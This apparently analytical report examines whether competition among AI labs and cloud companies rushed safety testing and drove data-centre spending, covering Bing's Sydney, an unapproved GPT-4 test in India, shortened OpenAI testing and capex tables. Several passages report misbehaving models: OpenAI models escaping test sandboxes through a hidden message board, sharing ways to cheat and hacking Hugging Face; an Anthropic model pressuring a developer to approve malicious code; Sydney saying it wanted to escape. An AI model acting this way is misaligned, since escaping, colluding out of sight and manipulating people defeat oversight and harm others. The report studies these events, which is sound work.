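Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon behaved strangely. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it produced messages calling itself Sydney, professing love for him and claiming that it wanted to escape from the search engine. Roose wrote that he felt "deeply unsettled", Mollman (2023) reported. Bing's answers tended to go wrong in long conversations, so Microsoft limited users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day. On 22 February, 15 days after the launch, Microsoft extended the chatbot to phones, according to *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023), an Associated Press report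 in Fortune. More than a million people in 169 countries had access by then.

Microsoft called Bing a work in progress and its first week a learning experience, according to ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress*. The company had safeguards in place before the launch, and Microsoft (2023) explained some of them that April, including a "metaprompt", standing instructions that steer the model's behaviour. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that linking the chatbot to search results made it more accurate.

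Microsoft also eliminated one of its largest technology ethics teams during these months. In October 2022 it moved most of the team, called Ethics and Society, to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings about Bing, and Microsoft laid them off in mid-March. Crampton said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. The break-up had begun before ChatGPT's release, so the race with Bard cannot have caused all of it.

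The clearest evidence that speed mattered to Microsoft's managers is a March email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about problems that Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run simply because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

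Later events do not support Schillace's argument. Google opened Bard six weeks after Microsoft launched the new Bing, yet by May 2026 Bard's successor, Gemini, had 900 million regular users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google could probably have spent several more weeks reviewing Bard without losing its market position. But nobody could be sure of that in March 2023, and a manager who accepted his argument had a strong reason to put off safety work.

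### The test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint process, run by a Deployment Safety Board, to review advanced models before release. Microsoft has said that the two companies used this process for GPT-4. But in June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had skipped it. He said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely, but did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

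Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, according to the Times article. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the India tests were Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and that the complaint rested on what some employees believed.

Later reporting supports Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article about a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in The New Yorker in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the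 breach", according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

It is less clear whether GPT-4 caused the strange behaviour in India. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing for more than a year (Al-Sibai, *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*). Fortune (2023) reported a complaint about Sydney from India dated 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the GPT-4 test was already under way by then, the panic over ChatGPT cannot explain why Microsoft went ahead without approval. The company may have been in a hurry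 to challenge Google Search, or it may simply have ignored a new procedure.

### How much of this was cloud rivalry?

Companies outside the cloud business felt the same pressure, which is the main reason to doubt that cloud rivalry caused the rush. Meta does not rent out computing power, yet its employees circulated memos in early 2023 urging the company to approve AI products faster. Amazon, a big cloud company, did not launch a public chatbot in those months. If competition for cloud customers had been the main cause, Amazon should have hurried and Meta should not have. A threat to a company's consumer products explains the pattern better.

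The evidence from inside the companies also concerns search. Google feared for its search business, which made most of its money, and Nadella was teasing Google about its dominance in search. Nobody in the Bloomberg and New York Times accounts gives cloud sales as a reason for hurrying Bard or Bing. *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* (Meyer, 2023) credits Microsoft with starting the race, but Google's code red came in December 2022, two months before the new Bing. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told The Washington Post that people had expected China to push American companies to move faster, "but looks like it's start-ups".

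OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computing power, though, and Microsoft had invested partly out of fear of Google's AI research. Cloud competition may therefore have contributed years earlier, through Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, even if it did not hurry the launches in 2023.

The race in search gave Microsoft and Google a new product to compete with in the cloud. Within weeks of announcing Bard, Google presented AI features for its cloud customers, including tools for writing documents and preparing presentations. By mid-2023, more than 11,000 organisations were using OpenAI's models through Azure, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft vs. Google and the Battle for AI Cloud Infrastructure*, and both companies told investors they would spend more on infrastructure.

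The rush put powerful models in front of the public sooner, but it did not create GPT-4, which Nadella had seen months before ChatGPT came out. Any faster progress in the technology itself came afterwards, from changes such as the creation of Google DeepMind and from the money that the chatbots' popularity attracted.

### From wrong answers to catastrophic risk

The harm from these launches was mostly factual errors, offensive messages and some distressing conversations. Google's reviewers had worried about false information, emotional attachment to chatbots and mass online harassment. These dangers are real but far smaller than a loss of human control over AI. Microsoft could also limit Sydney's conversations within days because it ran the chatbot on its own servers.

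Altman defended early release in a statement that appears in an article hosted by Kidd Lab. He wrote that showing people AI tools "while still somewhat broken" was critical for getting enough feedback to improve them. Microsoft's experience with Sydney partly supports him, since the company learned from it to restrict long conversations. But people in India had reported strange behaviour months before, so Microsoft could have found the problem without a wider release. Altman's argument also works only for mistakes that a company can undo. It would be a poor defence for releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the damage might be permanent by the time the feedback arrived.

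Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the competition "a race to the bottom", though Google did not lower every standard. Gennai was willing to accept a lower score for fairness but kept the 100% requirement for child safety. Google's managers were relaxing the standards they thought mattered less, so they might also have protected a test for catastrophic dangers. That would help only if they could recognise such a danger in advance, and they had just overridden reviewers who believed Bard was unsafe.

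The India test did less visible damage than the public launches, but it is more troubling. Microsoft bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, which existed to catch major risks before a model reached users, and OpenAI's directors were not properly informed. GPT-4 was not capable enough for the lapse to cause a catastrophe, but with a more dangerous model, the same lapse would have removed a check designed to prevent one.

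## Has rivalry since 2024 shortened safety testing or hurried releases?

Competition has led AI labs to weaken some of their safety promises, and OpenAI has shortened its testing at least once to meet a launch date. No document links shorter testing to a particular rival. The rivals in these cases were mostly other labs, or Google as a chatbot maker, and competition for cloud customers played little part.

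### GPT-4o's single week of tests

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the model's checks for catastrophic dangers into one week to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The checks were part of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had introduced in December 2023 to test whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to use it. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One complained that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

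OpenAI did not dispute the timing. A member of its preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the schedule was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had human testers in several cities ready to start. It had also agreed with senior managers that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. OpenAI did not publish the safety results until 8 August, 87 days after the announcement, in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024).

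It is well established that the test was short, but Google's part in it is guesswork. Nobody in the Washington Post's account gave Google as the reason for the launch date. OpenAI's announcement the day before Google's conference does look deliberate, and companies often time announcements this way to win headlines. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That complaint fits commercial pressure of any kind. If Google's conference did decide the date, OpenAI was competing for public attention to ChatGPT, which has little to do with competition to rent out servers.

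### From months to days

By April 2025, short safety tests seemed to have become normal at OpenAI. The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that testers had recently had only days to assess its newest models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". It names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. Of the three, only Google ran a big cloud business.

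When a reporter asked about the Financial Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published four days after the article. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, every covered model goes through these tests. Slower studies, some with human experts, follow if an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, wants more evidence.

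Automation reasonably explains part of the change. Software can run tests overnight that would take people weeks, and a modest update may need less testing than GPT-4, which was a big advance on earlier models. But the Financial Times's sources also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, which automation does not explain. Competition may also be why OpenAI wanted to release models so often.

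### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google published a short card 22 days later and a 17-page version with details of specific tests on 28 April, according to TIME. The tests found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a 2024 pledge to "publicly report" the abilities and risks of its models.

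Google denied breaking the pledge, and the pledge's words "publicly report" set no deadline. Google said the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But it told TIME it had given the institute the model only after the release. Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, said the card was missing because the release was "experimental", a label Google had also used for Bard. Days earlier, Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

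Publishing test results late is less serious than testing late. Doshi said Google had already run its own safety tests. If so, the delay kept outsiders from checking the results but did not make the model more dangerous. The institute's late access is more serious because its testers had no chance to warn Google before the launch.

Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw the thin documentation as a sign of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He may be right about the industry, but the accounts of this launch do not identify any competitor that Google was hurrying to beat. Cloud rivalry cannot be the main explanation, because Meta and xAI had no cloud business and behaved in much the same way. Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's, and by late August xAI had published no safety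 report for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool was 22 days late too.

### OpenAI's "code red"

In November 2025, about three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google's leaders, Google released its Gemini 3 model and put it into Google Search the same day. This alarmed OpenAI, and on 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He moved resources to improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising, according to a report by The Information summarised in Fortune (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1.

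The memo is good evidence that a rival's model changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but the rival's model may not have changed the release date of GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week". Business customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", and *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) points out that this would mean OpenAI had completed it before the memo. Executives also said OpenAI developed several models at the same time, according to *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (Axios, 2025).

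OpenAI had an obvious interest in seeming unhurried. Some employees had reportedly asked for a later release so they could improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. The report does not mention safety tests, so managers may have rushed the last stage of the work without shortening them.

Altman worried that ChatGPT would lose users to Gemini. OpenAI was also losing business customers to Anthropic, whose models had by some estimates overtaken OpenAI's in that market. Competition for business customers is closer to the cloud business, but Anthropic was winning it with a better product for programmers.

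### Escapes during testing

During tests in May and June 2026, a group of OpenAI models that were supposed to be solving cybersecurity problems set up a hidden message board, exchanged ways to cheat and broke out onto the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks. They then cleaned up the system, but the models escaped again two days later, and staff shut them down only after the models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own models, whose test systems a contractor called Irregular had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

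Helen Toner, who resigned from OpenAI's board in 2023 after supporting Altman's dismissal, blamed haste, saying the companies were "not taking the time to do things well". Security experts said basic precautions, such as watching the tests more closely or keeping the computers off outside networks, could have prevented the escapes or given early warning.

Toner's explanation is plausible, but the newspaper does not connect the lapses to a launch date or a competitor. The missing precautions were so simple that a lab in no hurry might also have overlooked them, and a contractor can misconfigure a network for a client with no rivals. The incidents are stronger evidence of the danger than of its cause. Bard's reviewers had worried about bad advice, whereas here a lab repeatedly lost control of its models while testing how dangerous they were.

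### Safety promises that depend on competitors

The labs' own policies provide the clearest evidence that rivalry affects safety. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

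If every lab followed such a rule, none could start a race to the bottom, because each would have to wait for another to lower its standards first. But one careless lab could lead all the others to lower their standards to just above its own. OpenAI's leaders would also decide for themselves whether the rule's conditions were met. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

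Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it plans to take regardless from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

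An appendix to the policy lists two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if necessary:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

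Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation that people who worry about race dynamics fear most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case. This gap already matters because the policy ties its definition of "highly capable" to a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and Anthropic stated in an amended share filing in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based that statement on what it expected from future models.

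The policy research centre GovAI was at first rather negative about the rewrite, but its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had, and that it added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers did not, "has not yet arisen". Expecting careless rivals was enough for Anthropic to change its promise. But a company that had simply found its promise too burdensome might also have blamed competition.

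Google set a similar condition in 2025, when it said that whether it followed its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It issued a new version of the protocols, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the new version an improvement but criticised its reliance on Google's internal judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders.

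A subtler form of the same reasoning is common among the cloud companies too. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Amazon, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all indicate in their policies that they consider how much risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if five labs in turn release models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, every lab can truthfully report that it added only a little risk, even though the increases add up.

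### Delays, outside testers and government orders

Labs sometimes hold models back. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra, its next major model, because internal tests suggested it might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help. The company reached this conclusion on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, expanded the testing of its safeguards and promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

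The delay is evidence against the claim that competition always outweighs other concerns, because Anthropic and Google could have used the time to gain on OpenAI. But OpenAI had just disclosed how its models hacked Hugging Face, and 15 Republican state attorneys general had told it that it might have broken the law. The delay may therefore show that legal and political pressure can outweigh competition, at least for a while. Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing its own incidents on 30 July. That lowered the chance of another escape, but it also meant Anthropic was learning less about what its models could do.

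Safety reporting has improved in some respects. By August 2025 OpenAI was publishing safety reports on the same day as launches such as GPT-5. Anthropic now asks outside reviewers to comment publicly on its risk reports within 30 days. Government testers also publish results that a lab might prefer to keep quiet. For example, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that an Anthropic model had created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code. The developer did not approve it. Labs that cared only about speed would have little reason to accept this much scrutiny, though some of it may be a response to new laws.

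The US government did the most to slow releases in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The legal publication Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the result was a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

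These interventions show that a government can override commercial pressure. They provide little evidence of how carefully the labs had tested, since Anthropic had already released the models it had to withdraw. They might even increase the pressure, because an order against one company gives its competitors time to win its customers, 19 days in this case. Government review therefore reduces the reward for rushing only if it treats all the labs alike.

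### What 272 experts thought

Many specialists regard racing as one of the most serious dangers in AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Racing among AI developers or states, listed as "competitive dynamics", scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity. It shared the highest score with two other risks, dangerous AI capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks.

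On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Alphabet's shares lost about that much value in a day after Bard's mistake about the telescope, so the definition includes events far milder than a loss of human control over AI. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

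A survey like this is weaker evidence of what labs do than even a single internal log would be if it showed a lab cutting a three-week test to one week after a competitor's announcement. Saeri and colleagues state that their percentages summarise what experts believe, not real-world frequencies. The experts were forecasting harm from every kind of race, including races between countries, and few of them can have seen a lab's testing schedule. Some probably formed their opinions from the same newspaper stories about OpenAI and Google, in which case their agreement adds little to those stories.

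### The figures that would settle it

To find out whether rivalry shortens safety testing, a researcher would need to know when the lab finished each model, when it began and ended safety testing, and when it released the model. The release date the lab had planned before a competitor's announcement would be especially useful.

A fair comparison of safety testing times would match models that made similar advances on earlier ones. The public figures fall far short of that. They are mainly six months for GPT-4, one week for GPT-4o and "days" for some later models, all from OpenAI, and these models differed greatly in how much they advanced on earlier ones.

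Counting days of testing can also mislead, because labs may test unfinished versions during training or replace human testers with software. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its policy to require a full assessment every six months instead of every three, or sooner if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. It said frequent assessments had crowded out more thorough ones. A researcher would also need to know how many hours staff spent on testing.

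The US government may already hold some of this information, because its framework gives officials access to models before release. The Information reported that in early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

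## Does one cloud company's spending drive up the others'?

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026, about three-quarters more than in 2025. Their budgets have risen together since 2023, which could be due to rivalry or to a shortage of computing power that affects all of them. When one company has slowed down, the others have not clearly followed. The public evidence fits shared demand somewhat better than rivalry, although much of that demand comes from labs that the cloud companies themselves financed.

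### Spending since 2022

Meta does not rent out computing power, but analysts usually count it with the three big cloud companies because it builds data centres on a similar scale. The investor Charles Fitzgerald has compiled these companies' capex every year for a decade. The table below, in billions of dollars, combines two of his annual reviews from Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, with the companies' latest plans.

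| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Over 53 | 53 | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Microsoft | About 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Google | 31 | 32 | 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Meta | Over 28 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | – | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

Most of the 2022 and 2023 figures are calculated backward from later growth rates. Google's 2022 figure comes from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge*. The table gives only a minimum for Amazon and Meta in 2022, because both spent less in 2023 than the year before. Voronoi put the 2022 total for these four companies and Oracle at $162 billion, so overall spending probably changed little in the year after ChatGPT appeared. It then grew by 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025.

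Published totals vary because the companies count capex differently, as the research group Epoch AI explains. Google reports the cash it pays for buildings and equipment. Microsoft also includes equipment it has received but not yet paid for, and finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's capex for 2025 is $83 billion counting only cash and $118 billion with these additions. Amazon's total also covers warehouses, robots and satellites, and AWS accounted for 72% of it in 2025.

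Differing financial years also cause confusion. Microsoft's year begins in July, so July to September is its first quarter and the other companies' third quarter.

### How the plans for 2026 grew

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) also tracked how much the companies told investors they would spend in 2026. The April column comes from an earlier edition on Platformonomics. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

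| Company | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | Over 640 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The October figures match what executives said that month. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, repeated the $220 billion plan (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, gave the figure of about $170 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

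Actual spending is on course to match forecasts. In the third quarter Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Google $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, for a total of just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon's figure includes finance leases, and without them the total would be about $207 billion.

The increase in planned spending since January is smaller than it looks, because about $30 billion of it comes from replacing Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft with the company's own number. Microsoft does not normally forecast its spending by calendar year, so Fitzgerald had to estimate it in January.

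Microsoft's apparent cut in July was a change in accounting. Microsoft (2026) told investors that it would assume its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. A long lease then covers a smaller share of a building's life, so more leases count as ordinary rent, which capex excludes. Hood said the company's investment plans were otherwise unchanged. Under April's definition of capex, the four companies' October total would be roughly $735 billion to $755 billion.

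Some of the extra money also covers higher prices rather than more computing power. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion plan to more expensive components (Gerut, 2026, *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*). Platformonomics reported that Amazon blamed the price of memory chips when it raised its plan by $20 billion in July.

One company's spending drives up another's most directly through prices. If Amazon orders more memory chips and the factories cannot make more, the price rises for Microsoft as well. Microsoft then spends more to build exactly what it had planned, which makes the AI race more expensive without making it faster.

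### Rivalry or demand: a worked example

There are two common explanations for the building boom. The rivalry explanation is that each company builds because it expects its rivals to build and is afraid of being left behind. The demand explanation is that customers want more computing power than each company can supply, so it would build whatever its rivals did.

An example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. In it, two cloud companies each decide whether to build more data centres or hold back. The table shows what one company earns, in arbitrary units.

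| Explanation | The company's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Hold back | 10 | 3 |
| Rivalry | Build | 9 | 6 |
| Demand | Hold back | 8 | 8 |
| Demand | Build | 12 | 12 |

Under rivalry, a company that builds loses 1 if its rival holds back (9 instead of 10) but gains 3 if its rival builds (6 instead of 3). If it thinks its rival will build with probability *p*, its average gain from building is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above one quarter. Two companies that would each earn 10 if both held back can end up with 6 each, because each thought there was more than a one-in-four chance that the other would build.

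Under demand, building earns 4 more than holding back whatever the rival does. Both companies build, and each earns 12.

Rivalry and demand would look the same to an outsider. Suppose both companies were holding back until ChatGPT appeared. If rivalry drives their spending, ChatGPT's success convinces each company that the other is about to build. If demand drives it, that success raises the profit from building. Either way, both budgets rise at about the same time and by about the same amount.

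To tell the explanations apart, one would look for a company that changed its spending for a reason unrelated to its rivals' customers. Suppose one company holds back because of trouble with its own finances. If rivalry drives spending, the other company should hold back too, because building would then mean a loss of 1. If demand drives spending, the other company should carry on as before, and might even build more to serve the customers its rival has turned away.

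A cloud company may add capacity because demand is strong, and do it quickly because it has competitors. If it runs short of servers, its customers can go elsewhere, whereas a monopolist could let them wait.

### Executives on the danger of spending too little

Several executives have said that spending too little is the greater danger. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was far riskier than overinvesting. In October 2026 Jassy said Amazon had to invest to keep its lead, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised "industry-leading levels of compute", a goal that depends on how much computing power other companies have.

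Hood's remark in October 2025 is harder to interpret. "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," she said, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). She probably meant that Microsoft was behind in meeting customer demand, since it had more orders than it could fill and planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% that financial year.

Nadella has sounded more cautious. In October 2025 he said that each time he decided to turn some business down, he felt better the next day, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. In July 2026 he told investors that "all of us are reading this 1873 as the book to be read", apparently referring to the financial panic of 1873, which followed a boom in railway building. These remarks suggest that Microsoft is worried about overbuilding and is not simply matching its rivals' budgets.

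All of these statements are weak evidence about motives, because executives made them to investors, who would rather hear about eager customers than about fear of a competitor. The private emails about Google that preceded Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI are more revealing than any of these earnings calls.

### Full order books

Sales figures support the demand explanation more strongly. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, growth rose from 28% to 39% at AWS and from 40% to 48% at Azure. Google Cloud's revenue was up 63% from a year earlier in the first quarter and more than 100% in the third. Growth sped up at all three companies, which suggests they weren't mainly taking customers from one another.

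Customers have also signed contracts for far more computing power than the companies can deliver now. The value of these unfilled orders is called a backlog. Google Cloud reported a backlog of $462 billion in April. Microsoft reported $678 billion for its cloud and other business products in July, and AWS had $578 billion by the end of September.

Hood said in October that Microsoft still had "demand that exceeds supply". Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up". Companies have an interest in saying such things, but Microsoft's July results are better evidence. Its engineers had got more work out of existing servers and brought new ones into use earlier than expected. Customers bought the extra capacity within the same quarter, which would not have happened if Microsoft had already built too much.

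The labs account for a large part of the backlog. Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion for goods and leases, mostly computing, in contracts that run as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that total, $70.7 billion is due within a year and about half before the end of 2030. Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

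These contracts are firm, but Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If they left, Anthropic would have to pay the cloud companies out of its savings or with new investors' money.

Some of the demand also comes from the cloud companies' own investments in labs. Amazon is a large investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two labs have promised to make purchases from AWS equal to about 43% of its backlog. Microsoft's backlog grew by 84% in the year to June, but by only 25% without OpenAI. If competition between cloud companies helped finance the labs, some of what looks like independent demand is a delayed effect of that competition.

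But customers other than frontier labs brought in nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June, although that revenue includes office software as well as computing power. They also accounted for all the growth in Microsoft's backlog between April and June.

### What rivals did when one company changed course

Microsoft's slowdown in late 2024 is the closest match to the test in the example. The company delayed some data centres, gave up leases for sites that would have used gigawatts of electricity, and told investors that its capital spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that forecast one quarter later.

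Microsoft's rivals did not slow down when it paused. In early 2025 Amazon planned to spend $105 billion that year, Google $75 billion and Meta up to $65 billion, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* (2025). All three spent more than they had planned. If fear of Microsoft had been driving them, its pause should have relieved some of the pressure to spend.

The test has flaws. Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time, and some of OpenAI's demand for computing may have moved to other suppliers. The pause was also too short for rivals to cancel projects they had already started. Either worry about competitors or a shortage of capacity for its customers could explain Microsoft's return to faster spending.

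At least some of the 2026 budget announcements came too close together to be responses to each other, although the rising amounts looked more like bidding. Meta announced up to $135 billion in late January. Google followed with up to $185 billion on 4 February, and Amazon announced $200 billion the next day, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon could not have planned $200 billion of spending overnight. In April, Google, Meta and Microsoft all raised their forecasts on the same evening, so none of them can have been responding to the others' increases.

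Data centres take years to plan, supply with electricity and build, so cloud companies are unlikely to react to each other quickly. Microsoft increased its capex by 45% in 2023, while Google's building did not speed up noticeably until more than a year after its "code red" over ChatGPT. AWS cut its capex in 2023, then more than doubled it in 2024. This order is consistent with Google and Amazon responding to Microsoft, but the new demand also reached Microsoft first, because it was running ChatGPT on its own servers.

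In July 2026 Google raised its spending forecast by $15 billion and said it could bring new capacity into use sooner. A week later Microsoft kept its plans the same. Amazon raised its forecast that month, but attributed the increase to memory prices. If cloud companies strongly tended to match their rivals' spending, Microsoft should have raised its plans too.

In October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. The cut seems at first like an ideal test of whether one company's spending affects the others'. Microsoft blamed late deliveries by other firms that supply it with computing power, so neither weak demand nor a change of strategy caused the cut. Google left its forecast unchanged that day, and Amazon did the same the next day, as the demand explanation predicts.

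We can learn little from the October cut, however. It was only about 3% of Microsoft's plan, and the delayed capacity was due to arrive in the first half of 2027, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026). Microsoft still wanted to build, so its rivals had no reason to think it was holding back, and they had hardly any time to respond.

Statistics on total spending cannot show which explanation is right either. Epoch AI calculated that the combined capex of these four companies and Oracle grew by about 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, which is compatible with both. A better study would collect many cases in which a problem delayed only one company, such as a local authority refusing permission for a data centre, and check its rivals' orders over the following year. Outsiders cannot do this because the companies do not publish their orders in enough detail.

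### Cash, debt and shareholders

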